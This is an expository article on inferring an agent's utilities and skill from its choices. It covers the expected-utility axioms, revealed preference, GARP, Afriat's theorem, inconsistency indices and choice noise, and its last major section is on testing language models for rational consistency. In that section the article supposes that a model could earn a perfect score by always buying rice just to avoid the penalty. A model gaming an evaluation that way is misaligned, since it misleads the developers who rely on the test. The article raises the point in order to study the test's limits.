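# Inferring an agent's utility function and intelligence from its choices

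## Agents, choices and utilities

Decision theory, economics and computer science all study how to infer what an agent wants from what it chooses. An observer watches an unfamiliar agent choose some options over others. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. From a record of these choices, the observer tries to work out what the agent wants and how good it is at getting it.

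An agent's utility function and its intelligence are hard to infer separately. Suppose someone takes a sure $1 million over an even chance of $3 million or nothing. The gamble is worth $1.5 million on average, so an observer who assumes that this person wants as many dollars as possible will consider the choice a mistake. In *Decision Theory FAQ*, a primer on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 (2013) argues that the first million may matter far more than the next two to someone with no money, in which case taking the sure million is sensible. The choice alone doesn't show whether the person is pursuing a common goal badly or a slightly different goal well.

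### Preferences and numbers

An outcome is a way things may turn out, to which an agent can attach a value. A lottery is an option that yields several outcomes with stated probabilities. An agent prefers one option to another when it ranks the first higher, and it is indifferent when it ranks them equally. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes in such a way that the agent prefers options with the higher probability-weighted average. That average is the option's expected utility:

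EU(L) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

where the x's are the outcomes that lottery L may yield and the p's are their probabilities.

An agent prefers outcome A to outcome B and B to outcome C, with utilities of 1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C. It can choose either B for certain or a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. The lottery has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, which is more than 0.6, so the agent chooses the lottery. If the chance of A drops to 50%, the lottery's expected utility drops to 0.5 and the agent chooses B. At 60%, the agent is indifferent between the two.

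That point of indifference gives the number 0.6 its meaning. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed measuring utilities by fixing the best and worst outcomes as the ends of a scale, then finding the chance of the best one at which the agent is indifferent between the lottery and an intermediate outcome. So 0.6 summarizes which gambles the agent would accept; it doesn't measure pleasure.

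Without lotteries, utility numbers contain much less information. In 1934 the economists Hicks and Allen pointed out that an observer could number a person's successively preferred positions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, or with any other increasing series, and each would fit the person's behaviour equally well. Economists call such numbers ordinal because only their order is meaningful.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

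So far the agent has weighed lotteries by their averages because the example had it do so. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from preferences alone and asked when an agent's preferences look like the maximisation of expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives their conditions as four axioms, which in plain words are these:

- **Completeness.** Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
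- **Transitivity.** If it finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in its ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- **Independence.** If it finds A at least as good as B, it still does after someone mixes both with the same chance of the same third thing.

An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function.

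The three outcomes illustrate the first half of the proof. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between B and some lottery between A and C, here the one with a 60% chance of A. Now take a lottery with an even chance of A and B. By independence, the agent is indifferent to replacing the prize B with its equivalent lottery. The agent then has a 50% chance of getting A directly and a 30% chance of getting it through B, for a total of 80%, and otherwise gets C. Any lottery reduces in this way to a single chance of getting the best outcome rather than the worst, and the agent prefers the lottery where that chance is higher. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, which here is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

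The theorem also determines the agent's utilities up to a positive affine transformation, which multiplies them all by one positive number and adds one constant, so that u′ = a·u + b with a > 0. Multiplying the utilities above by 10 and adding 5 gives 15, 11 and 5 for A, B and C. The lottery with a 70% chance of A now scores 12 against 11 for B, and the one with a 50% chance scores 10, so the agent chooses as before, as it would for every lottery. Squaring the original utilities gives 1, 0.36 and 0, which keeps the order of the outcomes but describes an agent with different preferences. This agent prefers the even lottery between A and C (0.5) to B (0.36), while the original agent prefers B.

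Two utility functions represent the same preferences over lotteries exactly when a positive affine transformation turns one into the other. The zero and the unit are conventions, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ratios of utility differences don't depend on these conventions, so the step from B to A is two thirds of the step from C to B on either scale. But no choice between lotteries can show how much an agent cares in absolute terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two people may rank three holidays alike and accept all the same gambles among them, even though one considers the best holiday a dream come true and the other considers it the best of a bad lot.

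Real agents do not always satisfy the axioms. The best-known violation involves a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In one version, someone draws one of a hundred tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 whatever the ticket and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the remaining one. Many people take the sure $2,400. The second choice is the same except that those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, which leaves a 34% chance of $2,400 or a 33% chance of $2,500. Many of the same people now choose the chance of $2,500.

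No utility function over sums of money fits both choices. The first requires 0.34·u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller. Decision theorists disagree about whether these people are irrational. Either way, an observer can't find a utility function that fits such choices without describing the outcomes in more detail than sums of money or allowing for mistakes.

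### What a record of choices can fix

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes that every comparison between lotteries is available. The set of lotteries must contain every mixture of any two of its members, so even three outcomes give infinitely many comparisons. An observer has only a finite record of choices, and usually did not select the options the agent faced. The theorem also assumes that the probabilities are given, though Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem covers agents that have to rely on their own beliefs.

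The agent above chose B over the lottery with a 50% chance of A, but chose the lottery with a 70% chance of A over B. If these are its only recorded choices, the utility of B is between 0.5 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. A third choice, such as one between B and a lottery with a 55% chance of A, could narrow this range a little.

Econometricians distinguish gaps in knowledge that more data can close from those it can't. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) counts over two dozen terms for kinds of identification. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind, together with the assumptions, would determine it uniquely. *Recent Developments in Partial Identification* (Kline and Tamer, 2022) uses the term "point identified" when there is a way to learn the exact value. A quantity is partially identifiable if unlimited data would narrow it to a set of candidates but no further.

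Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and an observer sets the utility of A to 1 and the utility of C to 0. If the observer sees only choices between sure outcomes, even a million of them will establish only the ranking, and B's utility could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The ranking is identifiable from such data, but B's utility is only partially identifiable. If the observer also sees choices between B and lotteries over A and C at every probability, B's utility becomes identifiable too. Whether a utility function is identifiable therefore depends on the data and the assumptions.

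Even when a utility function is identifiable, an observer may not be able to recover it from choices. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering utility*, object to decision theorists' habit of treating a uniqueness theorem as proof of such recovery. With three outcomes, an observer can approach the right value for B by using more and better-placed lotteries. In richer settings, they show, an observer can pick a utility function that fits each longer finite record perfectly and still converge to the wrong function.

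Their remedy is to study choices between options whose payoffs in money depend on how the world turns out, and to assume that the agent prefers an option that pays more whatever happens. For a wide class of theories of choice, this assumption is enough to make the estimates approach the truth. The assumption is mild for people and money, but an observer who faces a truly unfamiliar agent may not know of anything that it always wants more of.

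### A utility function and a goal

A utility function that fits an agent's choices need not correspond to anything inside the agent. For example, two programs might choose among lotteries over A, B and C. One stores the utilities 1, 0.6 and 0 for them and calculates each lottery's expected utility. The other looks up its choice in a table that someone filled in by hand. If the programs make the same choice in every case the table covers, the same utility function fits both programs' choices, but only the first program contains it.

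The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that theorists may take utilities as basic and derive what the agent should prefer, or take preferences as basic and derive the utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the second approach, as does work on revealed preference. A revealed preference is one that an observer attributes to an agent because of what it chose when something else was available.

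Philosophers disagree about what such attributions describe. On a behaviourist view, popular among economists, preferring tea to coffee is simply choosing tea in certain circumstances when coffee is on offer. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) argues against the recent defences of this view. One standard objection he sets out is that economists explain choices by citing preferences as their causes. If a preference is only a pattern of choosing, "she chose the vegetarian dish because she preferred it" means only "she chose it because she chose it".

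Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), this view implies that machines, plants and institutions have none, though an observer can often interpret their behaviour as if they did. Functionalists identify a preference by its causal role in producing behaviour, whatever it consists of, so they can ascribe preferences to people, animals and machines.

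An observer who only wants to summarise a record of choices can use the behaviourist reading without settling the dispute, but the dispute matters for prediction. Economists routinely fit a utility function to choices from some sets of options and use it to forecast choices from others, as Beck describes. This works for the program that calculates, but it works for the program with the table only until someone offers a lottery that the table does not list. The fitted function is then no guide to what the program will choose. Until that point, the observer cannot distinguish the two programs by their choices alone.

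### Skill, knowledge and luck

Intelligence here means skill at reaching goals. Knowledge also helps an agent reach its goals, but it is distinct from intelligence. For example, someone who has lived in a city for years may walk straight to the railway station, while someone who arrived that morning works out a route from the tram lines and the slope of the streets and gets there ten minutes later. The newcomer may well be the better navigator, since arrival time depends on both skill and knowledge. To measure skill alone, an observer has to test both people in a city that neither knows, or give both the same map.

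Luck can mislead an observer just as badly. crazy88 takes an example from a textbook by Martin Peterson. In 1700 King Carl of Sweden sent 8,000 troops against a Russian army about ten times as large, and won because an unexpected blizzard blinded the Russians. In Peterson's terms, the decision was right because it turned out at least as well as any alternative would have, but irrational because the king had no good reason to expect victory. An observer who rated his generalship on that battle alone would mostly be measuring the effect of the blizzard.

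The axioms above do not address an agent's skill. They take the probabilities in each lottery as given, so an agent can satisfy all four and still be very bad at working out which of its actions lead to A. Measures of skill are based on the results an agent brings about. One of them, optimisation power, expresses in bits how small a fraction of possible outcomes the agent ranks at least as high as the one it reached. An observer must already know the agent's preferences to apply this measure.

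### From Samuelson to agent foundations

The modern form of the problem goes back to 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed to rebuild the economic theory of demand on observable choices alone, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis", because economists at the time widely thought utility unmeasurable. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that a stronger condition on choices than Samuelson's yields everything that the theory of ordinal utility implies about demand. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite set of choices, and economists used his work to develop tests of whether a record of choices is consistent. Beck observes that a programme to get rid of utility had ended by producing the tools for deriving it. In computer science, Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998 for behaviour that unfolds over time. The observer sees what an agent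 does at each step and looks for a reward function, which scores single steps, that makes sense of the behaviour. This field became known as inverse reinforcement learning. In the 2010s researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and elsewhere began working on agent foundations, which includes the question of what makes a physical system an agent with goals. That question brings with it the harder version of the observer's second question, which is how to tell that something is good at getting what it wants before knowing what it wants.

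## How choices reveal an order of preference

Suppose an agent maximises expected utility, and an observer knows what probabilities it assigns to the outcomes of each option. If the agent takes lottery X when it could have had lottery Y, then EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). Writing out both averages and collecting the terms for each outcome gives

(p₁ − q₁)·u(x₁) + (p₂ − q₂)·u(x₂) + … + (pₙ − qₙ)·u(xₙ) ≥ 0

where the p's are the probabilities under X and the q's are those under Y. The observer knows the differences in probability and wants to find the utilities. A single choice establishes this inequality and nothing more.

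With three outcomes, a utility function is a point in three-dimensional space with coordinates u(A), u(B) and u(C). The points where the sum equals zero form a plane through the origin. The choice rules out every point on one side of that plane, and the remaining points form a half-space. Each further choice adds another plane through the origin, and the utility functions that fit all the choices are the points that lie in every permitted half-space.

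The two choices from the previous section show how much this can settle. The agent took B over an even chance of A or C, and it took a 70% chance of A, with C otherwise, over B. Suppose the observer doesn't know how the agent ranks the three outcomes. The choices give

u(B) − 0.5·u(A) − 0.5·u(C) ≥ 0

0.7·u(A) + 0.3·u(C) − u(B) ≥ 0

and adding them gives 0.2·u(A) − 0.2·u(C) ≥ 0. So A is at least as good as C to this agent, although it never chose between them. B has to lie between the two, because it is at least as good as one mixture of A and C and no better than another.

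A utility function that gives every outcome the same number also satisfies these inequalities, and all others of this kind, because the differences in probability add up to zero. Any record of choices is therefore consistent with an agent that doesn't care which outcome it gets. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a consumer who is indifferent between all baskets of goods could likewise have made any set of purchases, so the claim that someone maximises utility has no testable consequences by itself.

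To infer more, the observer needs at least one strict preference. If the agent strictly prefers B to the even chance of A or C, then the sum of the two inequalities is strictly positive and the agent strictly prefers A to B and B to C. The observer can assume that some preference is strict, or can try to show it by testing whether the agent still takes X when it must give up something small in exchange. But this test only shows a strict preference if the agent wants to keep what it gives up, so the observer must already know one thing that the agent wants.

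The two popular choices in Allais's example contradict expected utility only if at least one of the preferences was strict. The choices require the same sum of utilities to be at least zero and at most zero, so someone who was indifferent both times could have made both.

### From comparisons to a ranking

Transitivity lets an observer infer an agent's preferences between pairs of outcomes it never faced. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs. If nine observed choices show that the agent strictly prefers the first outcome to the second, the second to the third, and so on down to the tenth, the observer can infer its preferences in the other 36 pairs.

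An observer who doesn't know the order in advance can't pick those nine pairs, but still needs few comparisons. There are 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 strict orders of ten outcomes. In the worst case, each yes-or-no comparison eliminates at most half of the remaining orders. So 21 comparisons can separate at most 2,097,152 orders, which is too few, while 22 can separate up to 4,194,304. A simple method is to build the ranking one outcome at a time, comparing each new outcome with the middle of the ranking so far, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on. This takes at most 25 comparisons for ten outcomes, and the best known sorting procedure takes at most 22.

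No finite number of such comparisons would fix the sizes of the ten utilities, which is one reason why conclusions about order are much firmer. However, an efficient procedure skips any comparison whose result already follows from earlier ones, so it can't detect contradictions in the agent's choices. It would produce a consistent ranking even for an agent that chose by tossing a coin. To learn whether the agent has an order of preference at all, the observer also has to make some of the skipped comparisons.

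### What order alone predicts

A ranking of outcomes is enough to predict some choices between lotteries. Suppose an agent ranks A above C and can choose between two lotteries. The first gives a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, and the second gives a 50% chance of each. The first lottery's expected utility is higher by 0.1·(u(A) − u(C)), which is positive for any agent that ranks A above C, so every such agent should choose the first lottery.

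The general rule is first-order stochastic dominance. One lottery dominates another if, for every outcome in the ranking, it gives at least as high a chance of that outcome or something better, and for some outcome it gives a higher chance. For three outcomes, the difference in expected utility between lotteries X and Y is

[P_X(A) − P_Y(A)]·[u(A) − u(B)] + [P_X(A or B) − P_Y(A or B)]·[u(B) − u(C)]

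where P_X(A) is the chance of A under X. The ranking makes both differences in utility positive. If X dominates Y, neither difference in probability is negative and at least one is positive, so X has the higher expected utility.

If the agent must choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C, neither option dominates, because B gives a lower chance of A (0 against 0.5) but a higher chance of at least B (1 against 0.5). The expected utility of B minus that of the gamble is half the step in utility from C to B minus half the step from B to A. The agent therefore takes B if the step from C to B is larger and gambles if the step from B to A is larger, but the ranking doesn't show which is larger.

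### The axioms of revealed preference

Economists developed their consistency tests for shoppers, who choose a basket of goods at given prices on a given budget. From one purchase, an economist can compare the chosen basket with every other basket the shopper could have afforded.

Samuelson's weak axiom of 1938 forbids direct reversals, so a shopper who buys one basket when another is affordable never buys the second when the first is affordable. Houthakker's strong axiom of 1950 also forbids longer circles, such as picking x over y, y over z and z over x. Heufer (2009), in *Essays on Revealed Preference*, shows that the weak axiom implies the strong one only when there are two goods. With three or more goods, circles can have any length, so checking purchases in pairs isn't enough to rule them out.

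Both axioms are too strict for a shopper who is sometimes indifferent. Suppose apples and loaves cost $1 each, and someone with $10 buys six apples and four loaves one week and four apples and six loaves the next. This breaks both axioms, yet a person who likes the two baskets equally could do it. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, allows such ties and forbids only circles in which at least one preference is strict.

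GARP treats a preference as strict when the rejected basket cost less than the shopper spent, because the shopper could have bought that basket plus a little more of something. This assumes that the leftover money can buy something useful and that for every basket there is a slightly different one the shopper likes better, a condition economists call local non-satiation. Dziewulski and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Polisson and Quah that a utility maximiser can violate GARP when all goods come only in whole units, but not if the shopper can also spend on at least one divisible good, even one the observer doesn't see.

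### Afriat's theorem

It is easy to see that a utility maximiser who always wants more obeys GARP, since otherwise some basket would have a higher utility than itself. Afriat proved the converse in 1967. For any finite set of purchases, Dziewulski and colleagues list four equivalent statements:

- A locally non-satiated preference relation fits the purchases.
- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every purchase, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ·pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.
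- A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits the purchases.

Here xₜ is the basket bought in purchase t, and pₜ is the list of prices at the time. The term pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is how much more basket s would have cost than basket t at those prices. The utility of basket t is uₜ, and λₜ is roughly what an extra dollar was worth to the shopper at that moment. Like the inequalities for lotteries, these are linear in the unknowns uₜ and λₜ, so a computer can quickly check whether a solution exists.

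Two shoppers, Ana and Ben, each have $10 to spend on Monday and another $10 on Tuesday. On Monday apples cost $2 and loaves $1, and on Tuesday apples cost $1 and loaves $2. Both shoppers buy four apples and two loaves on Monday. On Tuesday Ana buys eight apples and one loaf, while Ben buys two apples and four loaves.

| Basket | Cost at Monday's prices | Cost at Tuesday's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, both shoppers: 4 apples, 2 loaves | $10 | $8 |
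| Tuesday, Ana: 8 apples, 1 loaf | $17 | $10 |
| Tuesday, Ben: 2 apples, 4 loaves | $8 | $10 |

Ana's choices are consistent. On Tuesday she could have bought her Monday basket for $8, so she strictly prefers her Tuesday basket. On Monday she couldn't afford the Tuesday basket, so her Monday choice doesn't contradict this. Afriat's inequalities for her are u_Tue ≤ u_Mon + 7λ_Mon and u_Mon ≤ u_Tue − 2λ_Tue. If u_Mon is 0 and both λ's are 1, u_Tue can be any value from 2 to 7.

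Afriat's construction then turns these numbers into a utility function for all baskets, including those that Ana never bought. It takes the smallest of the values uₜ + λₜ·pₜ·(x − xₜ) over all purchases. For a apples and b loaves this is

U(a, b) = the smaller of 2a + b − 10 and a + 2b − 5

On Monday every affordable basket has 2a + b ≤ 10, so none has a utility above 0, the utility of her Monday basket. On Tuesday every affordable basket has a + 2b ≤ 10, so none has a utility above 5, the utility of her Tuesday basket. On both days, therefore, she bought a basket with the highest utility she could afford.

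Ben's choices are inconsistent. On each day he could have bought the other day's basket for $8, so his choices imply that he strictly prefers each basket to the other. His inequalities are u_Tue ≤ u_Mon − 2λ_Mon and u_Mon ≤ u_Tue − 2λ_Tue. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2λ_Mon − 2λ_Tue, which is impossible when both λ's are positive, so no utility function in which more is always better can explain his purchases.

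A utility function is concave if the utility of a mixture of two baskets is at least the same mixture of their utilities. By Afriat's theorem, if a finite set of purchases at fixed prices is consistent with maximising some utility function, it is also consistent with maximising a concave one. The concavity therefore comes from the way the function is constructed and is not evidence about the person's tastes.

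The numbers are also not unique. *Adversarial Radar Inference* (2020), which applies the theorem to radar systems, describes the result as a set of utility functions. Any increasing transformation of a function that fits the choices will fit them equally well. More data can shrink the set. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) mentions conditions, due to the economist Andreu Mas-Colell, under which the consumer's utility function becomes fully identifiable as the number of purchases grows to infinity. Even then, because an increasing transformation changes no purchase, the data identify only the ranking of baskets, not how much more the consumer prefers one to another.

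Someone who needs a single function for forecasting has to choose one from the set. *Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes* (Grześkiewicz, 2025) does this with an algorithm called PEARL. If the purchases violate GARP, the algorithm first adjusts them until they satisfy it. It then starts with a guess at the utility function and revises it repeatedly. For each purchase, it finds the cheapest basket that, under the current guess, gives at least as much utility as the one the consumer bought. If that basket costs less than the consumer spent, the guess implies that the consumer wasted money, so the algorithm changes the function to reduce the gap.

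In simulations without noise, PEARL recovered the true parameters when Grześkiewicz gave it the correct form of utility function. For cases where the form is unknown, she introduces a flexible neural network, built so that its output is concave and rises with every good. She reports that PEARL beat standard methods of predicting demand on synthetic data with and without noise. But the predictions depend heavily on the chosen form. Two analysts who started from different forms could both fit Ana's two purchases perfectly and disagree about what she would buy on Wednesday.

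### Degrees of inconsistency

Dziewulski and colleagues note that real purchase records often violate GARP. A violation alone doesn't show how inconsistent the choices were, because a record fails the test whether one purchase in a thousand was careless or the choices were completely disordered. Economists have therefore proposed several measures of how far a record is from consistency.

The most common measure of inconsistency is Afriat's critical cost-efficiency index (CCEI), from 1973. It weakens GARP by counting a rejected basket as worse only if it cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which the contradictions disappear. The baskets Ben rejected cost $8 when he spent $10, so his index is 0.8. His purchases would make sense for someone who overlooks improvements worth up to 20% of the budget.

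Other measures treat the same two purchases differently:

- Varian's index lets each purchase have its own e. Lowering it to just under 0.8 for Monday alone removes Ben's contradiction, so Tuesday's purchase can keep a perfect score.
- The Houtman-Maks index looks for the largest consistent part of the record. For Ben that is one purchase out of two.
- Money-pump indices measure what a trader could extract. The trader buys each of Ben's baskets for $8 on the day when it is cheap and sells it to him for $10 at the prices of the day when he wants it, gaining $4 on Ben's $20 of spending.

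Varian argued in 1990 for measuring inconsistency in economic terms like these. The obvious statistical alternative is to predict what the shopper will buy and measure how far the actual basket is from the prediction. According to *Preference Regression* (Caradonna, 2023), Varian objected that a statistically large deviation may be economically unimportant, and a statistically small one may be economically important. For example, a shopper who switches entirely from one brand of rice to a nearly identical one deviates greatly in quantities but loses almost nothing.

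The economic measures have problems too. Caradonna notes that they are imperfect proxies for the quantities of interest, that many are hard to compute, that noise makes them difficult to handle statistically, and that people often draw conclusions from them that they don't justify. The CCEI can also equal 1 even though GARP fails. This happens when a circle depends on a rejected basket that cost exactly as much as the chosen one, because even the smallest reduction in e breaks the circle.

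### Tests that are easy to pass

A high score means little if almost any behaviour would produce it. For example, if a shopper spends all of $10 on Monday and all of $100 on Tuesday at the same prices, no pair of purchases can violate GARP, because the shopper could not have afforded Tuesday's basket on Monday.

The budgets that Ana and Ben faced cross, but they make a weak test. Suppose a shopper with no preferences picks a random point on each day's budget line, from all apples to all loaves. Monday's basket contains between 0 and 5 apples and is strictly affordable on Tuesday only if it contains more than 3⅓, which happens a third of the time. By symmetry, Tuesday's basket is strictly affordable on Monday a third of the time. A contradiction requires both, so the shopper fails the test one time in nine and passes the other eight. Ana's pass is therefore only weak evidence that she has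 stable preferences. Ben's two choices, however, cannot both maximize any fixed, increasing utility function over apples and loaves, though he may have made a mistake or the two days may have differed in some relevant way.

More purchases with crossing budgets and stronger assumptions about what the agent wants both make a test stronger. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example with a single purchase. Two states of the world are equally likely. A dollar to be paid in the first state costs $2, and a dollar to be paid in the second costs $1. A consumer with $2 buys one dollar in the first state. This satisfies GARP, because there is no other purchase for it to conflict with. But the same $2 would have bought two dollars in the second state, which gives the same 50% chance of a larger prize, so the purchase violates stochastic dominance. In 2017 Nishimura, Ok and Quah showed how to build an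 ordering such as stochastic dominance into GARP, so that a record passes the modified test exactly when some preference relation that respects the ordering fits it.

### Testing and training language models

In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes using such tests on large language models. Andrews observes that a researcher can generate as many choice problems as needed and check the model's answers against each other, so nobody has to supply correct answers. The researcher then calculates a penalty for inconsistency, which developers could report as a test result or use as a training signal.

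He describes three versions. The first tests stated probabilities with a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. If a model gives a 60% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain, and pays for bets accordingly, it pays $1.10 for a pair of tickets that return exactly $1 whatever the weather. The penalty measures this guaranteed loss per dollar of stakes, and is zero exactly when the stated probabilities can all come from one consistent set. The second has the model spend budgets at varying prices, tests the purchases for GARP, and uses 1 − CCEI as the penalty. Andrews proves that drawing prices independently and at random from continuous ranges avoids the flaw with exact ties, if each response depends only on the current problem and uses the whole budget. The third has the model divide money between states of the world, and tests whether one set of beliefs and one concave utility function for money can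 explain all its choices, following a 2015 result by Echenique and Saito.

These theorems are appealing because their conditions are both necessary and sufficient. A benchmark that checks only a few axioms may miss other contradictions, but if a model passes one of Andrews's checks exactly, no further test of the same answers can show that they violate the corresponding standard of rationality.

Researchers have already run some tests of this kind on language models. Andrews cites a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, budgets to allocate in tasks about risk, time, social preferences and food. Its average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than that of human subjects in comparable experiments. Andrews points out that the tasks involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so richer tests might reveal more contradictions.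 A 2025 study by Wen found that giving models a specialised role, such as biotechnology expert, substantially reduced their compliance with GARP. In 2026, Tak and colleagues found that models widely violated the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, but did so less when they reasoned more before answering.

Because roles and wording affect a model's answers, Andrews suggests assigning one role for each batch of questions and testing whether the answers in that batch are consistent. He would count it as a failure if the model contradicted itself when the same problem was described differently. A pass would show that the model's answers to those questions, in that role, fit some utility function. The model might fit a different utility function in another role, and it might contradict itself on the next batch.

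Passing also doesn't show that the utility function is a good one. Andrews stresses that a model could satisfy every axiom with terrible beliefs and terrible goals, and he offers the penalties only as a supplement to other ways of evaluating and training models. A model can also earn a perfect score on the budget test with very little thought. If it spends every budget entirely on rice, whatever the prices, its choices fit a utility function that values rice enormously and everything else only slightly. The score would be the same whether the model had that goal or had only learned that always buying rice avoids the penalty.

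## Why the sizes of utilities stay uncertain

Choices between sure outcomes reveal only an ordinal utility function, which ranks the outcomes. If an agent always takes A over B and B over C, utilities of 1, 0.999 and 0 fit its choices as well as 1, 0.6 and 0 do. In a cardinal utility function, the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers are also meaningful. An observer can try to measure these sizes by offering the agent lotteries, or by counting how often it picks each option when its choices vary. Both methods need stronger assumptions than inferring a ranking does.

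### Measuring with lotteries

With u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0 again, each choice between B and a lottery over A and C bounds u(B). If the agent chooses B over a 50% chance of A, but chooses a 75% chance of A over B, then u(B) is between 0.5 and 0.75. The most informative next question is whether the agent prefers B to a lottery at the midpoint, a 62.5% chance of A. Each answer to a midpoint question halves the interval, so ten questions reduce its width from 1 to 1/1024.

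An observer who can't choose the questions learns much more slowly. If the probabilities in the lotteries are random numbers between 0 and 1, the range of possible values for u(B) has an average width of about 2/(n + 1) after n choices, so it takes about 2,000 choices to narrow the range as much as ten well-chosen ones would. The probabilities may not even be random. If the agent is only ever offered 10% chances of A, which it turns down, and 95% chances, which it accepts, u(B) could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.95, however many choices the observer sees.

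With ten outcomes, the observer needs at most 13 comparisons to find the best and the worst, and then ten questions for each of the other eight. Learning every utility to within 1/1024 therefore takes at most 93 answers, compared with about 22 for learning only the ranking.

This precision is relative to the gap between the best and worst outcomes. Suppose A is winning $100, B is winning $50 and C is losing a leg. Hardly anyone would accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing a leg to turn $50 into $100, so after ten questions the observer would know only that u(B) is above 1023/1024. The same would be true if B were winning $20. To compare small prizes, the observer needs a milder worst outcome.

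Halving also can't correct for a careless choice. Suppose u(B) is 0.6, but the agent mistakenly takes the even gamble when the observer first asks. The interval becomes 0 to 0.5, which excludes the true value. The agent then picks B in all nine remaining questions, and the estimate rises towards 0.5. Such a long run of identical answers suggests an earlier mistake, and the observer can repeat the first question to check.

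### What unlimited lottery choices leave open

Even after unlimited questions, the observer still has to choose the zero and the unit of each agent's utility scale, so the utilities can't be used to compare how strongly two agents care about something. Suppose two people both have utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 for A, B and C, and there is only one A to give away. A may matter ten times as much to one of them, but their choices won't show it. Running both scales from 0 to 1 assumes that they care equally about getting A instead of C. Asking how much each would pay doesn't solve the problem, because a dollar may matter more to one than to the other. The same problem arises when comparing one agent at two times, because an agent that came to care half as much about everything would still make the same choices between lotteries.

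### From a preference to a utility function

Chambers and colleagues warned that an observer's estimates can converge to the wrong utility function even when the observer knows the agent's preferences perfectly. Suppose the agent's utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.6 and 0, and after the k-th batch of data the observer estimates them as 5 + 1/k, 5 + 0.6/k and 5. Each estimate is a positive affine transformation of the agent's utilities, so it fits every choice the agent could make. But as k grows, all three numbers approach 5, and the limit describes an agent that doesn't care which outcome it gets. Chambers and colleagues give a general version of this example, in which the estimates still converge to the wrong function even though the observer scales each list of utilities to the same overall size.

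If the utilities of two outcomes are fixed, the observer's estimates of the other utilities must approach the truth whenever the estimated preferences do. In the main theorem, the outcomes are sums of money between a lowest sum a and a highest sum b, with u(a) = 0 and u(b) = 1, and utility never falls as the sum rises. The utility of any sum x is then the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between x and a lottery that pays b with probability p and a otherwise. If the estimates of p approached a number that was too high while the estimated preferences approached the truth, the agent would have to be indifferent between x and a lottery it strictly prefers to x, which is impossible.

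The estimated preferences must therefore approach the truth first. Chambers and colleagues show that this happens in a suitable series of experiments under these conditions:

- The agent's preferences are continuous, so that a strict preference survives small enough changes to the options.
- The agent never ranks an option below another that it stochastically dominates in every state of the world.
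- The observer's estimates have both of these properties and reproduce every observed choice, including ties.
- The experiments use options arbitrarily close to every possible option, and eventually compare every pair of the options they use.

These conditions assume the agent never makes a mistake, so Chambers and colleagues prove a separate result for noisy choices. The observer picks the utility function that agrees with the largest number of choices. Under some restrictions on the possible preferences, this estimate approaches the truth if the agent picks the better option more than half the time, by a margin that doesn't vanish when the options are nearly equal. Requiring such a margin is demanding, because many agents choose almost at random between nearly equal options.

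In this result, the utility of a basket of goods is the number t for which the shopper would like t units of every good exactly as much as the basket. If a shopper likes four apples and two loaves as much as three of each, that basket has a utility of 3. The ranking of baskets alone determines this number, so it contains no information about which gambles the shopper would accept. The guaranteed bound on the error also shrinks slowly as more choices are observed. For two goods, and a shopper whose ranking of two baskets stays the same when both are scaled by the same factor, halving the bound takes 256 times as many choices.

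### Sizes from choice frequencies

Noise can itself provide information about sizes. If an agent picks A over B 95 times in a hundred and B over C only 55 times, it is natural to infer that the gap between A and B is larger. The softmax choice rule makes this exact. The agent picks option X with a probability proportional to exp(β·EU(X)), where β measures how reliably it picks the better option. When there are two options, this gives

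P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[EU(X) − EU(Y)]))

At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and when β is large it picks the better option almost every time. The natural logarithm of the odds that it picks the better of two options equals β times the gap in their expected utilities. An agent that picks the better option 73% of the time has odds of about 2.7 to 1, whose logarithm is about 1. A gap of 1 with β = 1 would produce this rate, and so would a gap of 10 with β = 0.1. More data can't distinguish these cases, because multiplying all utilities by ten and dividing β by ten leaves every probability the same.

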